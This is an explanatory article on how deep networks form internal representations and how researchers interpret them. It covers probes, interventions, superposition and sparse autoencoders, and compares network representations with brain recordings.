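# Interpreting deep networks that learn their own internal representations

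## What does it mean for a network to build its own internal representations?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple elements arranged in layers, and "deep" refers to the number of layers. The network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it. Engineers choose the layout and supply examples, and a training procedure then sets the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the function computes. Between input and output, the network produces intermediate sets of numbers that no engineer specified. These are its internal representations. Neuroscientists compare them with brain recordings, other scientists search them for clues about the things the training data describe, and AI safety researchers study them to find out how a model reaches its answers. All of these researchers have to work out what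 the intermediate numbers stand for, because nobody wrote it down.

### Units, layers and training

The basic element is the unit. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The result is one number, the unit's activation. A large positive weight means that an input pushes the total up strongly; a negative weight means that it pushes the total down. Units that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and the list of their activations is the layer's activation vector. The formula for one layer is

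h = g(Wᵀx + c)

Here x is the vector of inputs, W is the table of weights with one column for each unit, c is the vector of biases, and g is the nonlinear function, which acts on each entry separately. For a single unit j, the formula is h_j = g(Σ_i W_ij x_i + c_j). A common choice for g is the rectified linear function, g(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. The vector h is the input to the next layer. A layer's representation of an input is the activation vector that the input produces there. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

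Training starts from small random weights. The network processes an example, and a formula compares its output with the desired one. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used half the squared difference, summed over all output units and all examples:

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

where y is the actual output and d the desired one. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, how E would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers E: Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, with ε setting the size of the step. Suppose an output unit that merely adds up its weighted inputs produces 0.3 where the target is 1, and a hidden unit that feeds it has an activation of 1. The derivative for the connecting weight is (0.3 − 1) × 1 = −0.7. With ε = 0.1 the weight rises by 0.07, and the output moves a little closer to 1.

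Weights further back need an extra calculation because the desired value d is given only for the output, so a hidden unit has no target of its own. Backpropagation, the method in the 1986 paper, finds how the error depends on a hidden unit by taking the error derivative at the input of each unit that the hidden unit feeds, multiplying it by the connecting weight, and adding the results. It repeats this layer by layer towards the input. The procedure changes a hidden unit's incoming weights to reduce the final error, without specifying what the unit should represent.

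### A variable that the input does not contain

The smallest standard example is the exclusive-or function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias can do this. The bias must be 0 to give 0 for (0, 0), and both weights must then be 1 to give 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), but this makes the output for (1, 1) equal to 2. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), shows that the linear model with the lowest squared error outputs 0.5 in all four cases.

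One hidden layer with two rectified linear units solves the problem. The chapter's solution is

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output h₁ − 2h₂ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network can solve the problem because the hidden unit h₂ is active only when both inputs are on, information that neither input carries alone. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) pointed out in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that a network with no hidden layer could solve the problem if someone added a third input, equal to 1 exactly when the other two are both 1. Here, h₂ computes that value from the two original inputs.

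The target outputs do not require this particular solution. A network with h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and y = h₁ + h₂ also outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0, but its hidden layer holds different information. In the table's network, (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same activation vector, so the hidden layer does not preserve which input was on. The second network gives those two inputs different vectors but gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same one. The target requires only that the output unit can compute the right answers from the hidden layer, which means that inputs needing different answers must get different vectors.

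Training uses this freedom. The 1985 report first describes a network designed by hand, with direct connections from input to output and one hidden unit that detects when both inputs are on. It then describes training a network of the same shape, which solved the problem after 558 sweeps through the four cases. The trained hidden unit came on when neither input was on, which the report calls a sort of mirror image of the design. Training failed only twice in hundreds of runs.

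A slightly larger case comes from *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence. The task is "if x then y, else z". The textbook's own design uses one hidden unit to detect "x and y" and another to detect "not x, and z". In one training run, one hidden unit did become large only when x and y were both on. The other did the reverse of the design: it was active except when x was off and z was on, and it had weights like 2.47 and −2.74. Different runs can give quite different weights. Poole and Mackworth remark that it is hard to explain why even this network, with two hidden units, works.

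### Where the idea came from, and what it took from the brain

Neural networks began as models of biological neurons. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described simplified mathematical neurons that could represent logical functions, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a network that learned to classify. Perceptrons had intermediate elements, but people set the connections into them by hand, so those elements learned no representations. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that networks without suitable hidden units could not compute many functions. Networks without hidden units had a reliable learning rule, but there was no equally powerful rule for networks with them.

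Rumelhart and colleagues addressed this gap in 1986. They credited David Parker and Yann LeCun with inventing versions of the method independently, and Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying algorithm in 1970. The paper was influential arguably because it showed what hidden units come to represent. Its most striking example uses two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and had to activate the unit for the right relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about a person's age, nationality or kinship. Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on 100 of the 104 possible facts.

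They then looked at the six hidden units through which all information about the first person had to pass. One mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. Nobody had supplied "generation" as a variable; it emerged because it helped to predict the answers, and the network got the four remaining facts right. These descriptions of the units were the researchers' own interpretations, based on inspecting the weights. To make inspection easier, they had added a small constant decay of all weights during training. Still, the learned code clearly matches a concept people already have. Their 1985 report contains a less tidy example, in which a network had to pass eight patterns through three hidden units. In one run, the trained network used values of 0.5 as well as the zeros and ones of the binary code an engineer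 would expect.

Designers borrowed a few features from the brain. A unit, like a neuron, receives signals from many others and computes its own level of activity. Adjustable weights stand in for synapses, the junctions between neurons. According to *Deep Feedforward Networks*, the idea of using many successive layers of representation also came from the brain, and findings about neurons loosely guided the choice of functions that units compute.

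These networks also leave out much else about the brain. A neuron is a living cell that emits pulses over time, whereas a unit in the networks described so far is a single number, calculated once for each input. Those networks also have no feedback connections, though some other designs do. Poole and Mackworth's textbook, *Foundations of Computational Agents*, says that such networks "do not actually simulate neurons". The 1986 paper likewise called its learning procedure, in its form at the time, "not a plausible model of learning in brains". Most builders of networks no longer aim to copy the brain. They want a function that performs well on new examples, and they treat resemblance to the brain as at most a means to that end.

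### Three different things to find out

Discussions of neural networks often conflate three questions: how the network works, whether the brain works the same way, and what the phenomenon the network was built for is like. For a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions, the first question is which internal patterns produce the label "malignant", the second is whether a dermatologist's visual system relies on similar patterns, and the third is what actually distinguishes malignant lesions from benign ones.

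Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The family-tree paper identifies what several of the network's hidden units encoded, but it does not claim that anyone's brain stores relatives that way. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, by the philosopher Emily Sullivan, makes the corresponding point about phenomena using a much simpler model, Thomas Schelling's account of residential segregation. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30 percent of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated. Anyone can fully understand how this model works, but that alone does not show whether mild individual preferences segregate real cities. Other researchers tested that years later and found limited support. Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target. She also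 argues that scientists can learn about a phenomenon from a partly opaque model if the evidence for the link is good enough.

### Reading a variable, and testing whether the network uses it

Researchers have two basic tools for studying how a network works. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that they train to read a chosen variable from a layer's activation vector, leaving the network unchanged. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the layer contains information about the variable in an accessible form. In an intervention, researchers change or remove part of the network's activity while it is running and check whether the output changes as predicted.

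The exclusive-or network shows why a successful probe is not enough to establish that a network uses what the probe reads. If we add a third hidden unit, h₃ = x₁, to the network in the table and connect it to the output with a weight of 0, a probe can read x₁ from the hidden layer without error, which was impossible before. But changing h₃ never affects the output. The network does use h₂, which represents the conjunction of the inputs, because setting h₂ to 0 when both inputs are on changes the output from 0 to 2.

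Large networks rarely contain weights of exactly zero, but something similar happens in them. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a 12-layer vision transformer that counts black shapes in simple images. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and carries one activation vector per patch through its layers, along with a summary vector for the whole image. They intervened by copying a vector from the network's run on one image into its run on another. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the vectors of patches that contained objects with over 90 percent accuracy, but copying those vectors had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but copying the vector for a single object from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though that object was in both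 images.

Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the middle layers are still transferring information from the patches to the summary vector, and that by the final layers the transfer is over and the count left in the patches is no longer used. This seems plausible, but the evidence comes from one network and 20 pairs of artificial images. The count was also readable from background patches in the final layers, so replacing one object's vector may have left other copies in place. The failed intervention therefore does not prove that the network ignores the count everywhere.

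Part of the trouble is how people fit probes. A probe picks up whatever correlates with the variable, and *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) notes that in a finite sample, even a direction of activity that the network never uses will correlate slightly with the variable by chance. It proposes penalizing large probe weights and choosing the penalty's strength by how well interventions along the probe's direction work. Probes selected this way were largely faithful to what the network used, so probes can still be useful.

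A probe can also rely only partly on the features that affect a model's answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that reads "true" or "false" from the activity of a language model instructed to answer deceptively. They broke that activity into thousands of learned features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features that ranked high on both measures reversed the answer for 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on reversed it for about 6 percent, and removing random features reversed it for 1 percent.

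Interventions show that a part of a network matters, but they may leave several possible accounts of what it does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on exclusive-or, with two hidden layers of three units, small enough to list every possible subnetwork. They found 85 subnetworks that computed the function perfectly, each with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates. They then took two algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for groups of units that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's variables would. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with a total of 159 assignments of units to variables. Any of these accounts is enough for predicting and controlling the network, but identifying which algorithm it runs requires stricter criteria, and there is no agreement on those yet.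 The number of valid accounts fell when the researchers trained one network on several logic functions at once, which gives some hope for networks with more demanding tasks, but it rose steeply with network size.

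## How do learned features differ from the neurons they are compared with?

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that many neurons in a cat's visual cortex fire most strongly when a bar or edge at one particular angle appears in one particular part of the visual field. When engineers later trained deep networks to classify photographs and plotted the weights leading into the first layer, they saw very similar patterns, small patches that were light on one side and dark on the other, at many different angles. The similarity encouraged people to study a network's units as Hubel and Wiesel had studied neurons, by finding out what each one responds to.

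The resemblance is real, but much of it may come from the photographs used for training. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field described patches of natural images as sums of a few patterns from a learned set. Their procedure used neither labels nor a stack of layers, yet it also learned small slanted edges. Natural images are full of edges, so quite different systems can learn to detect them. The match is therefore weak evidence that the rest of a network resembles the rest of a brain.

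### Many units respond to unrelated things

Some units beyond the first layer can be interpreted one at a time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point to units in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, that clearly respond to curves. But many units respond to things with no obvious connection, and researchers call these units polysemantic. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, give the example of a unit that responds strongly to parts of both cats and cars. Someone who tested that unit only on animals would call it a cat detector, and wouldn't expect switching it off to affect the network's answers about cars. According to Elhage and colleagues, units with a single clean meaning seem rare in large language models.

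In some layers, there is little reason to expect individual units to correspond to features. A transformer, the design behind most language models, has a residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. If you multiply that vector by an invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights that read it by M⁻¹, the network gives the same outputs but the activation of every unit changes. What a unit responds to therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. This doesn't hold where a rectifier follows, because a rectifier acts on each unit separately, so features there have some reason to line up with units. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis. Polysemantic units also appear in those layers, however, and need another explanation there.

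### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer encodes more features than it has units by giving them directions that partly overlap. Others had speculated about it before 2022. Elhage and colleagues worked it out and showed it happening, in networks small enough to understand completely. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes their toy model in two lines, here with h for the hidden vector:

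h = Wf
f′ = g(Wᵀh + b)

The vector f holds the strength of each feature in the input. The network compresses f into a shorter hidden vector h, then estimates the original strengths from h using the rectifier g. Each column of W is one feature's direction. The matrix WᵀW holds the overlap between every pair of directions, which is how much the presence of one feature disturbs the estimate of another, an effect called interference.

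Take three features, A, B and C, and two hidden units. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so something has to overlap. Spacing the directions evenly, at 120 degrees, gives (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the overlap between any two is −0.5. With the biases at zero, the network reads back the following:

| Features present, each at strength 1 | Hidden vector | Readings of A, B, C before the rectifier | After the rectifier |
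|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, all the interference is negative, so the rectifier removes it and the network recovers the feature exactly. With two present, each is recovered at half its strength. With all three present, they cancel out, and the network's output is the same as for an empty input. The hidden units are polysemantic. All three features affect the first unit, which has an activation of 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with a similar case, three colours in two dimensions.

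Whether overlapping reduces error depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. The alternative is to give A and B a unit each and always report C as absent, which produces a squared error of 1 whenever C is present, or p on average. The overlapping arrangement produces an error of 0.5 when exactly two features are present and 3 when all three are, which averages 1.5p² + 1.5p³. At p = 0.1, that is 0.0165 against 0.1, so overlapping is about six times better. At p = 0.5, it is slightly worse, at 0.56 against 0.5. The two errors are equal at about p = 0.46, so superposition helps when features are sparse, meaning rarely present.

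Trained networks behave much like this. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two hidden dimensions to represent five features of unequal importance. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

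A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n, so larger layers have room for far more features. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that a nonlinear readout suppresses interference but also shrinks the true values, as in the second row of the table. A purely linear readout that must recover every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features. For some families of tasks, a network needs more width to compute with features than to store the results.

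Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that it is hard to say how far all this carries over to real networks. The experimenter chooses the features in the toy model, but nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so nobody can compare their number with the number of units. There is also no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as the properties humans can understand, but a network might use a property that nobody understands yet. They settled, loosely, on properties that a large enough network would reliably have a unit for, and admitted that this is slightly circular. A biologist can find a neuron under a microscope without a theory of what it encodes, but a researcher has to decide what counts as a feature before looking for one.

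### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

If a layer's activation vector really is a sum of a few directions from a long list, it should be possible to recover the list. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set out the standard form. The input x is an activation vector from the network under study. The encoder turns it into a much longer list of activations, most of them zero:

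f = g(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in the original layer, and together the columns form the dictionary. The list f gives the amount of each dictionary entry to add. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty S that grows as more entries become active or as their activations get larger, and λ sets its weight. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each input. Once training on a large body of text is complete, researchers look at the passages where an entry is active and try to name it, often with a language model's help.

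In the three-feature example, a dictionary containing the directions of A, B and C can rebuild (0.5, 0.87) exactly as one part A plus one part B, whereas the toy network's own readout gave only half of each. But the encoder cannot compute those amounts. To output 1 for A whatever else is present, its weights for A would have to be perpendicular to the directions of both B and C, and in a plane only weights of zero meet that condition. Researchers call this kind of shortfall the amortization gap. Because of it, a sparse autoencoder can have a good dictionary and still misidentify which entries are present.

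The penalty causes a different problem, which Leask and colleagues illustrate with coloured shapes. Suppose a network encodes three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six entries can represent each picture with two active entries, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have one entry for each combination, including "blue square", so only one is active at a time. Both rebuild the activations equally well, but the larger dictionary incurs a smaller penalty. Training will therefore tend to produce the larger dictionary, although "blue square" is no more basic than "blue" and "square".

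### Would another dictionary contain the same features?

Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would list a network's true features. Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries contain the same features, mainly using GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They compared entries by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The 1,536-entry dictionary had 657 entries with no close counterpart in the 768-entry one, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding such entries to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so they captured information it had missed.

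Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their entries can be broken down further. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the entries of a 49,152-entry dictionary from simpler parts. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given the descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. However, the parts accounted for only about 55 percent of the variance in the entries, so they do not fully reconstruct entries such as Einstein's.

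Even two dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. They paired entries across the two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. With about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent were shared. With 32,768 entries on the smaller Pythia 160M, 42 percent were shared, and even among nine runs, about 35 percent of a run's entries appeared in no other run. Many of the unmatched entries were still interpretable. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a layer's activity but should not be treated as a full list of the features the model uses.

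Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) replied in *Position* that much better agreement is possible. They cite a mathematical result that any two exact sparse descriptions must agree, apart from the order and scale of their entries, if no two sparse codes produce the same vector and the data contain enough different combinations. On language model activations, they reached a consistency of 0.80 with TopK, but this is an average similarity over matched pairs, so it isn't comparable with a 30 percent share. If 60 percent of pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60 percent would pass a threshold of 0.7.

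The two papers also disagree about which design learns more consistent features. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with ordinary rectified autoencoders than with TopK. Song and colleagues found that, on artificial data, TopK autoencoders recovered the true dictionary with a score of 0.97, against 0.63 for ordinary ones. But their data had exactly 16 features with three active at a time, and they gave the autoencoder both numbers, which nobody knows for a language model.

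The most detailed evidence so far comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each entry of one run reappeared in the others. The average was about 75 percent, but many entries came back in nearly every run and a smaller group came back in almost none. Removing the stable entries damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words. They differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the layer's activity each time, so they were not pure noise.

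This is much better than 30 percent, and dictionary size may be part of the reason. Gerasimov and colleagues used 16,384 entries, and Paulo and Belrose had found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow. A good part of a moderately sized dictionary therefore seems reproducible. But that doesn't answer Leask and colleagues, because two runs could both learn an entry for "blue square" and neither learn one for "blue". A convincing label isn't much reassurance either. Gerasimov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Heap and others in which sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random, untrained weights still produced entries with plausible explanations.

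### Features that are curves

So far we have described a feature as a single direction that can be present to varying degrees, but networks encode some things that do not fit this description. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. The paper also proposed a test for whether such a shape is one feature or several. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are, or that never occur together, as with breeds of dog. The weekday circle was much less reducible than typical groups of dictionary entries. Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found that the models used them to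 work out, for example, which day comes a given number of days after another.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, determines when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model receives text as a series of numbered chunks, with no view of the page, so it has to keep count of the characters. A probe that fits a straight line to the count explained 98.5 percent of its variance after the first layer. But the average activation vectors for counts of 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95 percent of their variation. The probe detected only the curve's steady rise in one direction and missed how it winds through the others, like a spiral staircase.

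Researchers call a curve or surface of this kind a manifold. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the curve winds because 150 separate directions would use up too much of the layer, while neighbouring counts along a straight line would be hard to tell apart. To check that the model uses the curve, they took a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long and replaced the activity for that count with the average activity for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they changed only the six-dimensional part.

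A dictionary splits such a curve into pieces. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten entries covered the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, for example, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar fragmentation with five designs of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B. For calendar years, some entries encoded the final digit, becoming active every ten years, while others encoded the decade. Bhalla and colleagues think this helps to explain why different seeds give different dictionaries, since there are many equally good ways to divide a curve. That fits the reproducible regions in the GPT-2 study, but is probably not a full explanation, because the unstable entries there mostly picked out word fragments and punctuation, which don't look much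 like points along a smooth scale.

The shape can also wrongly suggest that a feature is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that mentioning an early or late hour shifts a weekday's position on the circle towards the day before or after, which suggested that the circle encodes time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found evidence against it. Neighbouring days sit 44 to 60 degrees apart on the circle, but stating a clock time moved the position by at most 6.3 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much. When they pushed the model's internal activity halfway towards the next day in a sentence like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour hardly changed. Pushing it along a different direction, off the circle, shifted the prediction by one or two hours.

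Gupta and colleagues then moved the activity steadily around the circle at an early layer and watched what happened later in the network. Very little changed near each weekday and a lot changed in between, as one would expect of seven separate states. The change was smoother close to the output, so earlier demonstrations of smooth steering may partly reflect probability shifting from one day's name to the next. The model seems to arrange the days in a circle, but they could not find any meaning in the gaps between them. This doesn't undermine the character count result, where the measured values themselves trace out the curve, but anyone who draws a smooth line through a handful of points should check that the model uses the space in between.

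### Neurons respond to mixtures too

Neurons can also be hard to label. Hubel and Wiesel worked at an early stage of visual processing, and neurons elsewhere often have responses that are much harder to describe. A neuron has mixed selectivity when its response depends on several variables at once. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues described this in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember a sequence of objects. Many neurons responded to particular combinations of the task, the objects and their order, and much of the information was in the population as a whole.

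Mixed selectivity can be useful for the same reason as the hidden unit in the exclusive-or network, which was active only when both inputs were on. Once some neurons respond to combinations, a later neuron can compute a complicated function just by adding up its inputs. Superposition has a different benefit, which is to pack many features into fewer units, whereas in the monkey experiment a few variables were spread over many neurons. A recording from one cell or unit could look the same in either case. Longon and colleagues treat mixed selectivity as the neuroscientist's name for polysemanticity, which seems right as a description of recordings, though the causes may differ. They also find that superposition can make a network and a brain look less alike than they are.

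Curved features also have a biological counterpart. Each place cell in the hippocampus fires when an animal is in one part of its surroundings, and the cells' ranges overlap so that the group as a whole tracks the animal's position. Gurnee and colleagues compare their ten character-count entries to place cells, which they closely resemble. But dictionary entries, unlike place cells, are produced by a fitting procedure that tends to cut curves into overlapping pieces, so some of the resemblance may come from the sparse autoencoder. The entries did recur in dictionaries of different sizes, and the curve appears without any dictionary, so the pattern is at least not an accident of one fit.

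### Which physical differences matter for interpretation?

If both systems mix signals, they differ on this point partly in degree. Their physical differences are larger, but not all of them affect how we should interpret a network.

A standard feedforward network gives the same activation every time it processes the same input, but the number of pulses, or spikes, that a neuron emits varies even when an experimenter repeats the same picture. Neuroscientists usually average over repeats to get a value they can compare with an activation, but this discards the timing of individual spikes and any information it carries. Feedback from later visual areas to earlier ones can also change a neuron's response to a picture over a few hundred milliseconds, so anyone comparing it with a feedforward layer has to choose which moment to use.

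Backpropagation uses an error from the network's output, whereas a synapse seems to have only local information, such as the activity of the two neurons it joins, and broadcast chemical signals like dopamine. This difference is relevant to whether a brain could learn the same features in the same way, but it matters little for studying what a trained network encodes, because the weights are fixed after training and researchers can examine them however they were learned.

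Spikes use a lot of energy, and the human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so there is pressure to keep most neurons quiet most of the time. Artificial networks don't face the same pressure, because ordinary computer hardware uses about as much energy to calculate a unit's activation when the result is 0 as when it is 5. A sparse code found in a brain area is a property of the brain, whereas the sparsity in a sparse autoencoder is imposed by the researcher. Finding a sparse list of features this way does not by itself show that the network's own code is sparse.

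The difference that most affects interpretation may be that researchers have much better access to networks than to brains. Simon, Kunin and colleagues point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that a researcher can record every weight, activation and gradient in a network, and that networks are hard to understand because of their complexity. Electrodes reach only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain. Gurnee and colleagues could replace a character count inside a running model, leave everything else unchanged and try again with another number. No one can yet edit a quantity spread across a population of neurons that precisely, so claims about neural codes have to rely much more on correlations.

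## How is a network's representation compared with a brain's, and what does a match show?

Suppose researchers show the same 1,000 photographs to a person in a brain scanner and to a trained network. For each photograph, the scanner records one response from each of many small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels, and the network produces one activation in each unit of a chosen layer. This gives two tables with one row per photograph, but the columns are voxels in one table and units in the other. We have no reason to expect unit 12 to correspond to voxel 12, or to any single voxel, and one table may have thousands more columns than the other. Any comparison therefore needs a rule about which differences count. The two most common methods, linear predictivity and representational similarity analysis (RSA), use different rules, so they can give different results for the same pair of tables.

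### Predicting the brain from the network

Linear predictivity measures how well a weighted sum of a network's units predicts each voxel or neuron. Researchers first set some photographs aside for testing. On the rest, they look for weights w_j and a constant b so that

ŷ_i = b + Σ_j w_j x_ij

comes close to y_i, the recorded response to photograph i. Here x_ij is the activation of unit j. The usual method, ridge regression, picks the weights that minimize

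Σ_i (y_i − ŷ_i)² + α Σ_j w_j²

where the second term discourages large weights and α sets how strongly it does so. The researchers then fix the weights, predict the responses to the test photographs, and compare the predictions with the recordings. They report either the correlation between the two or

R² = 1 − Σ_i (y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ_i (y_i − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average recorded response. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the model did no better than guessing the average every time.

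The test photographs are essential because a layer often has more units than there are photographs. With 1,000 photographs and 2,000 units, some set of weights will usually reproduce any 1,000 responses exactly, even random numbers. Cross-validation makes better use of the data than a single split. Longon and colleagues, for example, divided their images into five parts, tested each part using weights fitted on the other four, and averaged the five scores.

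Even a perfect model would not reach an R² of 1, because a brain's response to the same photograph varies from one showing to the next. Suppose that each response is the sum of a stable part, which depends on the photograph and has variance V_s, and noise with variance V_e. Averaging over k showings divides the noise variance by k. A perfect model would predict the stable part and miss the noise, so its R² would be

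noise ceiling = V_s / (V_s + V_e/k)

If the noise has twice the variance of the stable part (V_s) and the person sees each photograph three times, the ceiling is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6, and the highest possible correlation is its square root, about 0.77. Researchers can't observe V_s directly, but they can estimate it from how well the responses to repeated showings agree. In this example, the responses from any two showings would correlate at about 0.33.

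Dividing a model's score by the ceiling gives the share of the predictable variation that the model captures. With a ceiling of 0.6, for example, an R² of 0.45 becomes 0.75. Longon and colleagues used recordings from four people who each saw 10,000 images three times, and they divided each correlation by the average ceiling of that person's voxels. With so few showings of each image, the estimate of the ceiling is uncertain, and an estimate that is too low inflates the model's score.

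Linear predictivity can be high even if no single unit in the network resembles a neuron. Apart from the effect of the penalty, mixing the units with any invertible matrix leaves the score unchanged, because refitting the weights can undo the mixing. The score also measures only how well the network predicts the brain, so a layer that encoded everything in a brain area, plus many things the area does not encode, would still predict the area perfectly. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, recommend calculating R² in both directions and using the lower value. This is sensible for two networks but harder to apply to a brain, because the recordings might fail to predict a layer only because they miss most of the neurons.

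### Comparing tables of similarities

RSA, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, avoids having to match columns at all. Researchers first calculate how similar the network's responses are for every pair of photographs. If H is a matrix with one column for each photograph's activation vector, the representational similarity matrix is

RSM = HᵀH

and its entry for photographs i and j is the dot product of their two vectors. Many studies use the cosine instead, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the vectors, or a measure of distance. The researchers build the same kind of matrix from the brain recordings. Finally, they list the entries for all the pairs, counting each pair once, and correlate the two lists.

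With three photographs, the lists might look like this:

| Pair | Cosine in the network | Cosine in the brain area |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Dog and car | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Cat and car | 0 | 0.1 |

The correlation between the columns is 0.89. A real study with 1,000 photographs would have 499,500 pairs. Basic RSA has no weights to fit, so it needs no training set. Noise in the recordings still lowers the score, so researchers need a noise ceiling here too. They often estimate it by comparing each person's matrix with the average matrix of the other participants.

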